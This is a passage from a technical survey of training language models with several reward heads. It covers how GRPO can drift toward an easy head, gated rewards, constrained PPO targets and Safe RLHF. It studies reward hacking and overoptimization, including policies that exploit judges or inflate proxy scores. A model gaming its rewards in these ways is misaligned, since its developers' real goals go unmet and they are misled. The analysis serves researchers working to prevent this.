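| Primary | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the primary action gives a correct answer 91% of the time, and the easy action does so 10% of the time.

Now take a *symmetric* rule, meaning one that treats the heads alike. It pays $b$ when a response satisfies neither head, $m$ when it satisfies exactly one, and $h$ when it satisfies both. The expected rewards are

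$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{easy}} = \eta h + (1-\eta)m$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{primary}} = \eta h + (1-\eta)\big[\rho m + (1-\rho) b\big]$$

The term for joint success cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{easy}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{primary}} = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)(m-b)$$

The gap equals the chance that an honest attempt earns nothing, multiplied by the value of one success. If the rule adds the two heads' scores, the easy action averages 1.10 and the primary action 1.01, even though the primary action is right nine times as often.

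Whether preferring the easy action counts as multi-reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the developers care only about correctness, the primary action is better by $(1-\eta)\rho$, so it is hacking whenever the success rate $\rho$ is above zero. If they also value brevity, with true weights $w_P$ on the primary head and $w_A$ on the easy one, it is hacking only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the primary action in the example is worth 0.83 and the easy action 0.19. With the same weights, the easy action would be better on a prompt with a 5% success rate.

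### From any start, eventually

The policy in the model holds one adjustable number for each action, called a logit, and converts the three logits into probabilities. On average, a training step changes the logit of action $j$ by

$$\Delta\theta_j = \alpha\, \pi_j\, m_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\pi_j$ is the action's current probability and $m_j$ is its average advantage. A common action therefore moves faster than a rare one with the same advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product to forecast how real models change during reinforcement learning. Its forecasts became more accurate when they combined how common a behavior was before that stage with the behavior's advantage under the reward.

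Because of the factor $\pi_j$, training can favor the primary action at first and disfavor it later. The table below shows this for the sum of the two heads under plain policy gradient, where the advantage is the expected reward minus the policy's average, not divided by a standard deviation. Probabilities are listed in the order null, easy, primary.

| Policy | Average reward | Change in easy logit | Change in primary logit |
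|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.51 | $+0.030\alpha$ | $+0.225\alpha$ |
| 0, 0.10, 0.90 | 1.02 | $+0.008\alpha$ | $-0.008\alpha$ |

In the first row, both actions earn more than the average because half the responses earn nothing, and the primary action gains more because it is more common. By the second row, the null action has disappeared, so the policy's average reward lies between those of the two remaining actions. The primary action falls below that average because it occasionally fails, and training begins to suppress it.

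Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues generalizes this result to any symmetric rule that never gives a lower reward for satisfying more heads and gives a higher reward for satisfying one head than for satisfying neither. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action nonzero probability. The theorem covers an unweighted sum, a maximum, and a sum of log-sigmoids, which on yes-or-no rewards produces exactly the same GRPO advantages as the unweighted sum. The proof extends to plain policy gradient and to Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, so that division does not cause the failure.

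The proof compares the easy action with the primary action while holding the rest of the group fixed. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. The easy action's reward is at least as high as the primary action's in every matched case, and strictly higher when the primary action fails, so its average advantage is also higher. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so once the null action has nearly vanished, the easy action must have a positive average advantage and the primary action a negative one.

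The theorem describes the eventual result, which can take a long time to reach. Starting from the policy in the table's first row, with groups of eight and a step size of 0.1, GRPO needed 10,235 iterations to give the easy action a probability of 99%. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a starting probability of 1% for the easy action, it needed about a million. In the first run, the true reward rose before it fell, so developers who stopped early would have seen an improvement.

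Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* puts more emphasis on how a model's properties before reinforcement learning shape the outcome. Its toy model illustrates, among other ideas, a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. In the two-channel model, the same dynamic lets whichever action starts out more probable take over when the easy and primary actions earn equal rewards. The rewards are equal under a symmetric rule if $\rho$ or $\eta$ equals 1.

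The minimum rule is similar. It gives no reward for a single success, so $m = b$, the gap in expected reward is zero, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The easy and primary actions both earn 1 with probability $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. The rule rewards a serious attempt and a lucky guess equally, so training favors whichever action started with the higher probability. If $\eta$ is zero, every reward is 0 and the policy doesn't change. The minimum removes the pull toward the easy action but creates none toward the primary action, and it also mostly failed in Li and colleagues' language-model experiments.

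### How GRPO erases a small weight

An obvious remedy is to give the easy head a small weight. This makes the rule asymmetric, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. Under plain policy gradient the remedy works, and the primary action wins when $w_A/w_P$ is below $\rho$.

Under GRPO, it depends on what else is in the group. Suppose the weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, and the policy writes eight answers to a hard problem. Two are short and wrong, and six are long and wrong. The rewards are 0.1 for the short answers and 0 for the others, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. Each short answer gets an advantage of

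$$\frac{0.1 - 0.025}{0.0433} = 1.73$$

With a weight of 0.001 instead, the mean and standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, and the advantage would still be 1.73. When a group of $n$ responses has only two reward levels and $K$ responses have the higher one, each of those $K$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, whatever the distance between the levels. Training therefore reinforces a short guess here as strongly as it would a correct proof.

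The weight has an effect only when some response earns the primary reward. Change one of the six long answers to a correct one:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, long | 0.9 | +2.62 |
| 2 wrong, short | 0.1 | −0.13 |
| 5 wrong, long | 0 | −0.47 |

Training now discourages the short guesses slightly. The outcome therefore depends on how often a group has no correct answer. If each response has a 10% chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight have no correct answer. If the chance is 1%, 92% have none.

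Li and colleagues computed the largest safe weight on the easy head, as a fraction of the weight on the primary head, for prompts where no response can satisfy both. They used two starting policies. One chose the primary action 85% of the time and the easy action 5%. The other chose the primary action 10% of the time and the easy action 60%.

| Success rate $\rho$ | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, primary action starts ahead | GRPO, easy action starts ahead |
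|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any smaller weight | any smaller weight |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

"None found" means the easy action won at every ratio down to 0.001. In the row for $\rho = 0.3$, the first starting policy answers correctly 25.5% of the time, so about 9% of its groups contain no correct answer. The second answers correctly 3% of the time, so about 78% of its groups contain no correct answer, and the weight is erased in most of its groups.

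GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards helps on prompts the policy can usually solve. If seven responses earn 0.9 and one earns 0.89, the lower one gets an advantage of −2.65, which is why GRPO tolerates larger weights than plain policy gradient at success rates of 0.7 and 0.9. On hard prompts, the division hurts. Li and colleagues found no safe weight at success rates of 0.2 or lower even when the primary action started ahead, or at 0.45 or lower when the easy action did.

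A real training set mixes easy and hard prompts, and a single global weight would have to be safe for the hardest of them. Dr. GRPO drops the division, which restores the simple threshold $w_A/w_P < \rho$, but that threshold also approaches zero as prompts get harder. The thresholds are less strict when some responses can satisfy both heads. With $\eta = 0.1$ and an initial policy that favored the primary action over the easy one, GRPO at a success rate of 0.3 was safe up to a weight ratio of about 0.26, close to the plain policy-gradient value. In the language-model experiments, lowering the weight could delay the collapse but did not reliably prevent it.

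### Paying for the easy head only after success

Li and colleagues propose a gate instead. With the primary head as the gate, or "anchor" in their terms, the reward is

$$R = R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $R_P$ and $R_A$ are the primary and easy rewards and $\lambda$ sets how much the easy reward adds. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and every wrong answer earns 0. With more than two heads, $\lambda R_A$ becomes a weighted sum over all the heads other than the gate.

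In the group of eight with no correct answer, all the rewards are now 0, so the policy doesn't change. In a group of four with one correct short answer, one correct long answer and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1.51 for the short answer, +0.30 for the long one and −0.90 for each wrong one. Training reinforces both correct answers, but the short one more strongly.

If $\eta$ is below 1 and $\rho$ is above 0, GRPO's average update under the gated reward drives the probability of the primary action to 1 from any start, for any positive $\lambda$ (Theorem 2). The expected-reward gap now favors the primary action by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$. A response that earns only the easy reward gets zero credit, which standardization can't magnify. Because zero is the lowest possible reward, the response's advantage can never be positive. From the start where the summed reward took 10,235 iterations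 to reach the easy action, the gated reward took 395 to reach the primary action.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects how fast the policy converges, but not what it converges to. In every case that Li and colleagues computed, a larger $\lambda$ made convergence slower. Convergence is also slow when $\rho$ is small or $\eta$ is near 1. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.95$, it took 1.2 million iterations from a start that favored the easy action. If the policy can earn the primary reward only by chance ($\rho = 0$), the guarantee no longer holds, because the two actions earn the same reward and the policy converges to whichever it favored at the start.

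The theorem assumes that the developers used the right head as the gate. Suppose they used brevity instead. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong short answer would earn 0.5 and a correct long one would earn 0. The easy action would lead by $(1-\eta)/(1+\lambda)$ on every prompt, however skilled the policy. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the lead would be 0.45, five times as large as under the plain sum.

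### Choosing the gate by drift

Developers who know which head matters most can simply name it. For cases where they don't, Li and colleagues trained the starting model briefly on each head alone, for 300 steps in their experiments, and measured how far each trial run moved it. They used the head with the smallest movement as the gate, discarded the trial policies and began the real training from the original model. The measure is the KL divergence per generated token:

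$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]}{\text{average response length of } \pi_k}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_k$ is the policy trained on head $k$ alone. The idea is that the starting model almost never uses shortcuts, such as always giving the same negative number, so a policy that adopts one has to move far from $\pi_0$.

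The direction of the divergence matters because this version averages over responses from the trial policy, which include the new shortcut, while the opposite version averages over responses from the starting model, which almost never include it. If a shortcut takes over 5% of a policy's output and the rest stays the same, the opposite version can't exceed 0.051, however unusual the shortcut is. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, where the new 5% lay six standard deviations from the old center, this version gave 0.70 and the opposite version gave 0.05.

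The method chose correctness as the gate in all eight of Li and colleagues' comparisons on the two Qwen models, where the easy head's drift was 2.8 to 23 times as large. The opposite divergence would have chosen brevity in one of them. Dividing drift by response length also seems to have been important. On Qwen3-1.7B, the drift per token was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. If the brevity policy's answers averaged nine tokens, a length Li and colleagues mention for such policies, its total drift per response was about 31. The correctness policy would exceed that total with answers longer than 108 tokens, and its answers were hundreds of tokens long, so without the division the method would probably have chosen the wrong gate.

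The two-channel model suggests that the method can also choose the wrong gate. In that model, a fully trained trial policy that settled on action $j$ has a drift of $-\log \pi_0(j)$, so the method selects the action the starting model already prefers. One starting policy in the weight table chose the easy action 60% of the time and the primary action 10%. The drifts would be 0.51 and 2.30, and the easy head would become the gate. Small weights also failed most often from this starting policy.

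One experiment came close to this situation without going wrong. Before training, 64% of the programs that Qwen3-1.7B wrote exited within 3 milliseconds, the behavior the easy head rewarded. The drift for that head was still 16 times as large as for correctness, perhaps because the trial run settled on one narrow kind of trivial program that the starting model rarely wrote.

Low drift can have other causes. A head that almost every response already satisfies, such as a check that the answer is in English, gives training little to change, so its drift would be small. If it were the gate, it would nearly always be open, and the formula would reduce to a weighted sum of the remaining heads. A head that no response satisfies would cause no drift and, as the gate, would block every reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and their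 method requires at least one head without a rare shortcut.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs require rewards of 0 or 1, which fits answer checkers and unit tests but not learned reward models, whose scores vary continuously. With continuous scores, a gate that multiplies the heads no longer protects the primary head unless developers first set a threshold on that head's score. But continuous scores can also help. If the primary head gives partial credit, answers in a group still score differently on that head even when none is fully correct, so standardization doesn't make the easy head the only signal.

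A more serious simplification is that $\rho$ never changes. Training in the model can change how often the policy attempts a problem, but it can't make the policy better at mathematics, which is the purpose of real training. Skill matters a great deal for weighted sums. In the weight table, raising the success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the safe ratio from "none found" to 0.88 for the policy that starts out favoring the easy action. In practice, the outcome may depend on whether the policy learns to solve the problems before it learns to skip them, since it gets no more practice once it stops attempting them. Under a symmetric rule, improvement narrows the gap but closes it only when the policy never fails.

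The model also has only one prompt and a separate logit for each of the three actions. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a shortcut it learns on hard problems can spread to problems it could have solved. Successes on easy problems can spread in the same way.

The theorems describe the average update, but actual training uses random samples. Li and colleagues checked the difference in one setting, where the two actions earned equal rewards and the easy one started ahead, 42% to 28%. The easy action won all 300 random runs of GRPO, taking a median of 2,433 iterations to reach 90%, compared with 2,416 for the averaged version. When the two actions started equal, the outcome was random, and the easy action won about half the runs.

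The analysis also omits the KL penalty, which makes the starting model have a lasting effect on the result. In the example with expected rewards of 1.10 and 1.01, if the starting model chooses the easy action 5% of the time and the primary action 45%, the best policy under the penalty chooses the easy action about 21% of the time with a coefficient of 0.1 and 99.9% of the time with a coefficient of 0.01. A suitable coefficient may be hard to find. In the language-model experiments, a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse and a strong one prevented learning.

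Finally, the method requires one head to take priority. If the developers consider helpfulness and harmlessness equally important, neither is an obvious choice for the gate. Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Theories of how behaviors spread

Other researchers have asked more generally which behaviors become common during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation that biologists already use to describe natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait of the responses themselves, it reduces to

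$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is the amount of the trait in a response, and $\omega$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. A trait spreads if the responses that have it tend to become more probable, whether or not any head rewards it.

They tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's hint. The reward depended only on correctness, and the hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation's estimates closely tracked how much influence wrong hints gained over the model's answers.

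In the two-channel model, wrongness is a trait of this kind. Neither head rewards a wrong answer, but most responses from the easy action are wrong, so wrong answers become more common as the policy chooses that action more often. The Price equation holds for any update, so it can't predict on its own where training will end. Li and colleagues can predict this because their model specifies how the probabilities change, though only for three actions.

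*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the deliberate pursuit of reward, more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking came to dominate when training was varied enough, even if it was very rare at first.

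The two-channel model has only one prompt, so it can't represent this effect. A bare guess earns the brevity reward on any problem, but it fails on tasks where length doesn't count. A policy that identifies the easiest head to satisfy on each task could exploit all of them. Training on more varied tasks might favor that general strategy over any particular shortcut, by the logic of *Physics of RL*. Li and colleagues' two theorems don't address this possibility, although a correctly chosen gate would still deny credit to a response that satisfies only the easy head.

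However, exploiting an easy head doesn't require such a strategy. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, in which it reasons about what would earn reward and acts on the answer. A model can do either without the other. The policy in the two-channel model consists of three probabilities and can't reason, yet under a symmetric rule it still ends at the easy action.

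## Experiments that hold each reward at a target

A gate controls when a head earns credit, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can push that head's score. Moskovitz and colleagues instead gave each head a target score and trained the policy to reach it without exceeding it. To their knowledge, this was the first study of overoptimization with several reward heads. The study was small, and most runs took 8 to 10 hours on a single graphics card. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset.

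The METEOR head used a formula for comparing texts to score how closely the policy's line matched the real next line in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent head used a classifier that sorted lines into categories such as questions and directives, and it gave 1 if the policy's line fell into the same category as the real one and 0 otherwise. Neither head came from human preference judgments.

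No people rated the results either. The evaluator averaged six other text metrics, of which three measured word overlap with the real line and three measured the diversity of the text. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics because their average rose and then fell as a policy maximized either head, and they say the average wasn't meant to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints prevent that fall, but not whether people would prefer the resulting conversations.

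### Finding the targets

Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on one head at a time, without a KL penalty, and tracked the evaluator's score to find where each head stops being useful. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that trains an extra network to estimate expected reward. As the head's score increased, the evaluation score rose up to the head's proxy point and then fell.

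A proxy point found this way may be wrong once both heads are in use, because training on one head also changes the other. Suppose that the true quality $q$ depends on the scores $x$ and $y$ of two heads as follows:

$$q = 3x + 3y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$$

Quality is highest, at 3, when both scores are 1. If the developers train on $x$ alone and $y$ stays at 0, quality peaks at $x = 1.5$. It peaks at $x = 1.29$ if $y$ rises half as fast as $x$, and at $x = 1$ if the two rise together. The apparent proxy point of one head therefore depends on how strongly the heads are correlated. In the half-as-fast case, developers who tested each head separately would set both targets at 1.29 and get a quality of 2.76.

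Moskovitz and colleagues pooled the measurements from all ten single-head runs, five for each head. They fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both heads' scores, ignored regions with little data, and used the highest remaining point as the joint targets. These were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the targets found one head at a time. No run had reached that combination, so the joint targets were predictions. In a later test, policies trained toward them scored higher than those trained toward the separate targets.

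### How the multipliers work

The constrained methods that worked best try to keep the policy close to the starting model while each head meets its target. They look for a balance point of this expression, called the Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu}\ \ v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $v_0$ is the negative of the KL divergence from the starting model, $v_i$ is the average score on head $i$, $\theta_i$ is the head's target, $\mu_i$ is its Lagrange multiplier, and $N$ is the number of heads. Training changes the policy to raise the expression and changes the multipliers to lower it, moving each multiplier in the direction of $\theta_i - v_i$. If the intent score averages 0.40 and the target is 0.48, the intent multiplier rises, so intent counts for more in the next update. Once the average passes 0.48, the multiplier falls.

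Ordinary PPO training often adjusts the KL penalty in a similar way. In a scheme from Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty coefficient grows when the policy is farther than a set distance from the starting model and shrinks when it is closer. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that this coefficient behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, and extend the idea to the reward heads.

Unlimited multipliers made training unstable, so they converted each one into a bounded weight $w_i$. They also computed a separate advantage for every head and mixed the advantages afterward:

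$$A = \Big(N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big) A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i A_i$$

$A_0$ is the advantage for staying close to the starting model, and $A_i$ is the advantage on head $i$. For a floor, the weight is the sigmoid of the multiplier, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. For an exact target, it is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the multiplier, so it lies between −1 and 1.

The negative range lets training push an inflated score back down. Suppose intent is below its target and has a weight of 0.5, while METEOR is above its target and has a weight of −0.4. A response scores better than expected on both heads, with advantages of 1 on intent and 2 on METEOR, and has an advantage of 0 on closeness to the starting model. Its mixed advantage is

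$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.3$$

so training makes it less probable. Under a floor, the METEOR weight could fall to about 0 but no further. The mixed advantage would then be about 0.5, and training would reinforce the response even though METEOR was already too high.

Moskovitz and colleagues also made two smaller adjustments that helped. They used little momentum in the multiplier updates, because strong momentum kept weights high long after a target had been met. Early in training, PPO's estimates of future reward were too inaccurate to show whether the policy was meeting its targets, so they measured this from the rewards the policy actually received.

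### Which version worked best

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods. In the table, "closeness" means a low KL divergence from the starting model.

| Method | What it maximizes | Requirement for each head |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | fixed weighted sum, with a limit on KL divergence | none |
| PPO-SAT | negative squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | none |
| All-PPO | fixed weighted sum | at or below its target |
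| μ-PPO | closeness | at or above its target |
| ξ-PPO | closeness | exactly at its target |

The two methods that maximized closeness did best, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead of μ-PPO at the end of training. The differences were moderate, with plotted evaluation scores ranging from about 0.58 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison was fair to PPO and PPO-SAT, which each got ten preliminary runs to find good weights, as many as the constrained methods needed to find their targets.

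The scores on the heads may explain why ξ-PPO did best. Its scores ended close to both targets, while μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its target because its constraints only set a minimum. All-PPO stayed below its targets but scored worse than the other two constrained methods. Its objective pushes the scores up while its constraints push them down, and the multipliers and scores swung widely throughout training in one run that Moskovitz and colleagues show.

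The methods differed more when Moskovitz and colleagues trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with the settings they had chosen for the original length. ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable. Fixed weights suit a particular training length, because a policy that hasn't passed a proxy point after 128,000 steps may pass it later. This result is the most relevant to exploitation, because extra training gives a policy more time to inflate a score.

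The targets had to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both by 10%, the policy improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower evaluation score. Raising both by 10% also reduced performance, and the formula for the mixed advantage shows why. If neither head can reach its target, both heads' weights climb toward 1, and the weight on closeness falls toward $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. Training then raises both heads without keeping the policy close, which the targets were meant to prevent.

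Even the best policies wrote poorly. In one sample conversation, a doctor told a patient with a sore throat that an examination was necessary. For the next line, the ξ-PPO model generated a sensible question about a fever, while the PPO model generated a complaint that the patient was always busy. But when another speaker said a university had rejected them, the ξ-PPO model generated the reply "What did you do?" The real reply was sympathetic.

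### The cost of knowing when to stop

The main limitation is that developers must measure performance on the true goal to set the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues could do this as often as they liked because their evaluator was a formula. If the true goal is human approval, each measurement requires people. The researchers suggest that well-funded developers could occasionally pause training to ask human evaluators, but they would prefer a method that didn't need this. Their evaluator also influenced training, even though it was never part of the reward, because they used it to set the targets and the weights for PPO.

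Searching for the targets during a single training run reduced the computation needed. The search used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. The method starts with three candidate pairs of targets, which form a triangle on a graph with one axis for each reward. The policy is trained toward each pair in turn and its evaluation score is measured. The method then replaces the worst pair with a point on the opposite side of the line through the other two, stretches or shrinks the triangle depending on the result, and repeats.

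The search performed well in 256,000 training steps, whereas ten preliminary runs plus a final one took about 1.4 million. The first candidates had to be close to the starting model's scores, because otherwise the search produced combinations that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The researchers also limited each pair to an eighth of the run. Some searches ended at a local peak of the fitted surface instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so a starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a decent pair. They recommend tests with more than two heads.

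### Limiting harm while maximizing helpfulness

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues also published in 2023, constrains only one of its two scoring models. Both models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. The policy is trained to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score, called the cost, below a limit. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran the process three times, collecting new comparisons and retraining both scoring models in each round.

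Their multiplier update works on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the multiplier positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

$J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size. In the later rounds, the limit was −3 and $\alpha$ was 0.04. If the average cost is −1 and $\lambda$ is 1, $J_C$ is 2 and $\lambda$ rises by about 8%. If the average cost falls to −5, $J_C$ is −2 and $\lambda$ falls by about 8%. Zero marks the boundary between harmful and harmless responses, so a limit of −3 requires the average to be well on the harmless side, which leaves less room for individual harmful responses.

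After three rounds, human labelers judged 2.45% of the model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. The model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human comparisons. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer its responses to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

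This result can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought new data. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. A more direct test of the combination rule compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but those policies still improved less than the one trained with Safe RLHF.

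This result is somewhat surprising, because in theory the constrained optimum also maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of weight. The best weight may have been between the seven that Dai and colleagues tried. Or a changing weight may help during training, even if it ends at a value that a fixed weight could match. Moskovitz and colleagues favored an explanation of this kind for their own results, noting that fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers from the start doesn't guarantee that training will reach the constrained optimum.

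The multiplier also depends on the quality of the cost model. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. Asking labelers about helpfulness and safety separately also seems to have improved the data. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

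Safe RLHF offers less protection against exploitation than exact targets do. It reduces the weight on cost once the policy is safe enough, so the policy has little incentive to keep lowering its cost score with more cautious refusals. But it doesn't cap the helpfulness score. If long or confident answers score well, the constraint doesn't stop the policy from going past the helpfulness head's proxy point, as long as those answers don't raise its cost.

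### Judges for each task

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) extended constrained training to more tasks and a larger model, to address reward hacking and conflicts between many goals. They write in the abstract that developers often choose the weights on reward models and data by intuition, and that such choices don't generalize. Their proposed method, constrained generative policy optimization, gives each task its own reward models and training settings, and uses a "mixture of judges" to check responses against the task's constraints.

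They tested the method on Llama 3.0 70B, ten times the size of the model in Safe RLHF, and trained the model for five tasks at once: general conversation, following instructions, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety. The technology outlet Synced reported that the method consistently outperformed PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model (He, 2024).

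This is better evidence than the GPT-2 experiment gave that constrained training can work on a large model with many goals. It is weaker evidence about the combination rule itself, since the system also differed in its reward models and settings, and a comparison with PPO and DPO can't separate those effects. The policy can also still exploit the judges, because a response that fools a judge counts as meeting the constraint. The protection therefore depends on the judges' accuracy.

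### Choosing the limit

Later work mostly extends the Safe RLHF design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several variants. HC-RLHF aims to guarantee with high confidence that the trained policy meets its safety constraint. RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average, because an acceptable average can hide some very harmful answers. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

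The limit on harm still determines the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) varied the limit for a policy that started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Under a strict limit, the multiplier rose, then fell once the policy met the constraint. Looser limits produced policies that were more helpful but less harmless. With a multiplier, developers therefore don't have to choose a weight, but they still have to decide how much harm to accept.

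*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reversed the roles by maximizing safety with a floor on helpfulness. The policy trained on about 74,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF project's data and chose between only two candidate responses for each. It started 0.2394 points below the helpfulness floor, and training cut the shortfall to 0.0006 while also raising the safety score. On about 7,000 test prompts, the shortfall was zero. These results show that the optimization works, but they provide little evidence about exploitation, because the policy couldn't write new responses that the heads would misjudge.

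### A steady score can hide a change in quality

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested ξ-PPO as a baseline in conditions closer to modern practice than the GPT-2 experiment. The policy was Alpaca-7B, and the only reward came from a learned reward model with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, labeled the training data for the smaller ones and served as the held-out evaluator. To set the target, the researchers ran unconstrained PPO several times, recorded the reward at which the evaluator's score began to fall in each run, and used the most cautious value.

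The constraint held the head's score near the target. But the evaluator's score kept changing, so the researchers concluded that the head's score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization has begun. Response lengths also varied unpredictably and were less stable than with any other method compared.

The same paper's measurements suggest an explanation. During ordinary PPO training, the policy increasingly wrote responses containing tokens that would have been very unlikely in the reward model's training data. In comparisons involving such responses, the reward model agreed with the evaluator only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for more familiar ones. Because a target fixes only the average score, a policy can hold that average steady while replacing good responses with unfamiliar ones that the reward model overrates.

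The paper's method, behavior-supported policy optimization, addresses this by assigning a very low value to tokens that are improbable under the reward model's training data and leaving other tokens' values alone. It achieved the highest evaluator scores in the comparison. However, the experiment had only one head, so it can't show whether several targets would restrict a policy more than one does.

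Part of the instability may have come from the multiplier. The researchers replaced the tanh function with clipping between −1 and 1 because tanh made the multiplier react too slowly in their short runs. The slope of tanh is 1 at $\mu = 0$, where the weight is 0, but only 0.07 at $\mu = 2$, where the weight is 0.96, so the same violation changes the multiplier about a fourteenth as much. A weight close to 1 therefore takes a long time to come down after the policy has reached its target.

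### Getting the final policy to settle

The swings in All-PPO have a cause common to any method that adjusts a policy and its multipliers together. The multiplier rises while the policy violates a constraint, so by the time the policy complies, the multiplier is too high and pushes the policy further than necessary. The multiplier then falls, and the policy drifts back into violation.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple class of problems. In the smallest case, one player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to lower it, so the balance point is $x = y = 0$. With a step size of $\alpha$, the updates are

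$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the balance point by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is always more than 1, so the players spiral away from it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

Standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies produced during training, and only under conditions that neural networks don't meet. Developers instead deploy the last policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that averaging a large model's parameters isn't possible in practice.

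Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is an optimistic update, which anticipates the next step. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the current gradient for the multiplier, $g_t$, with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the violation was 0.5 at the previous step and is 0.3 now, the update uses 0.1. The multiplier grows more slowly before the policy reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

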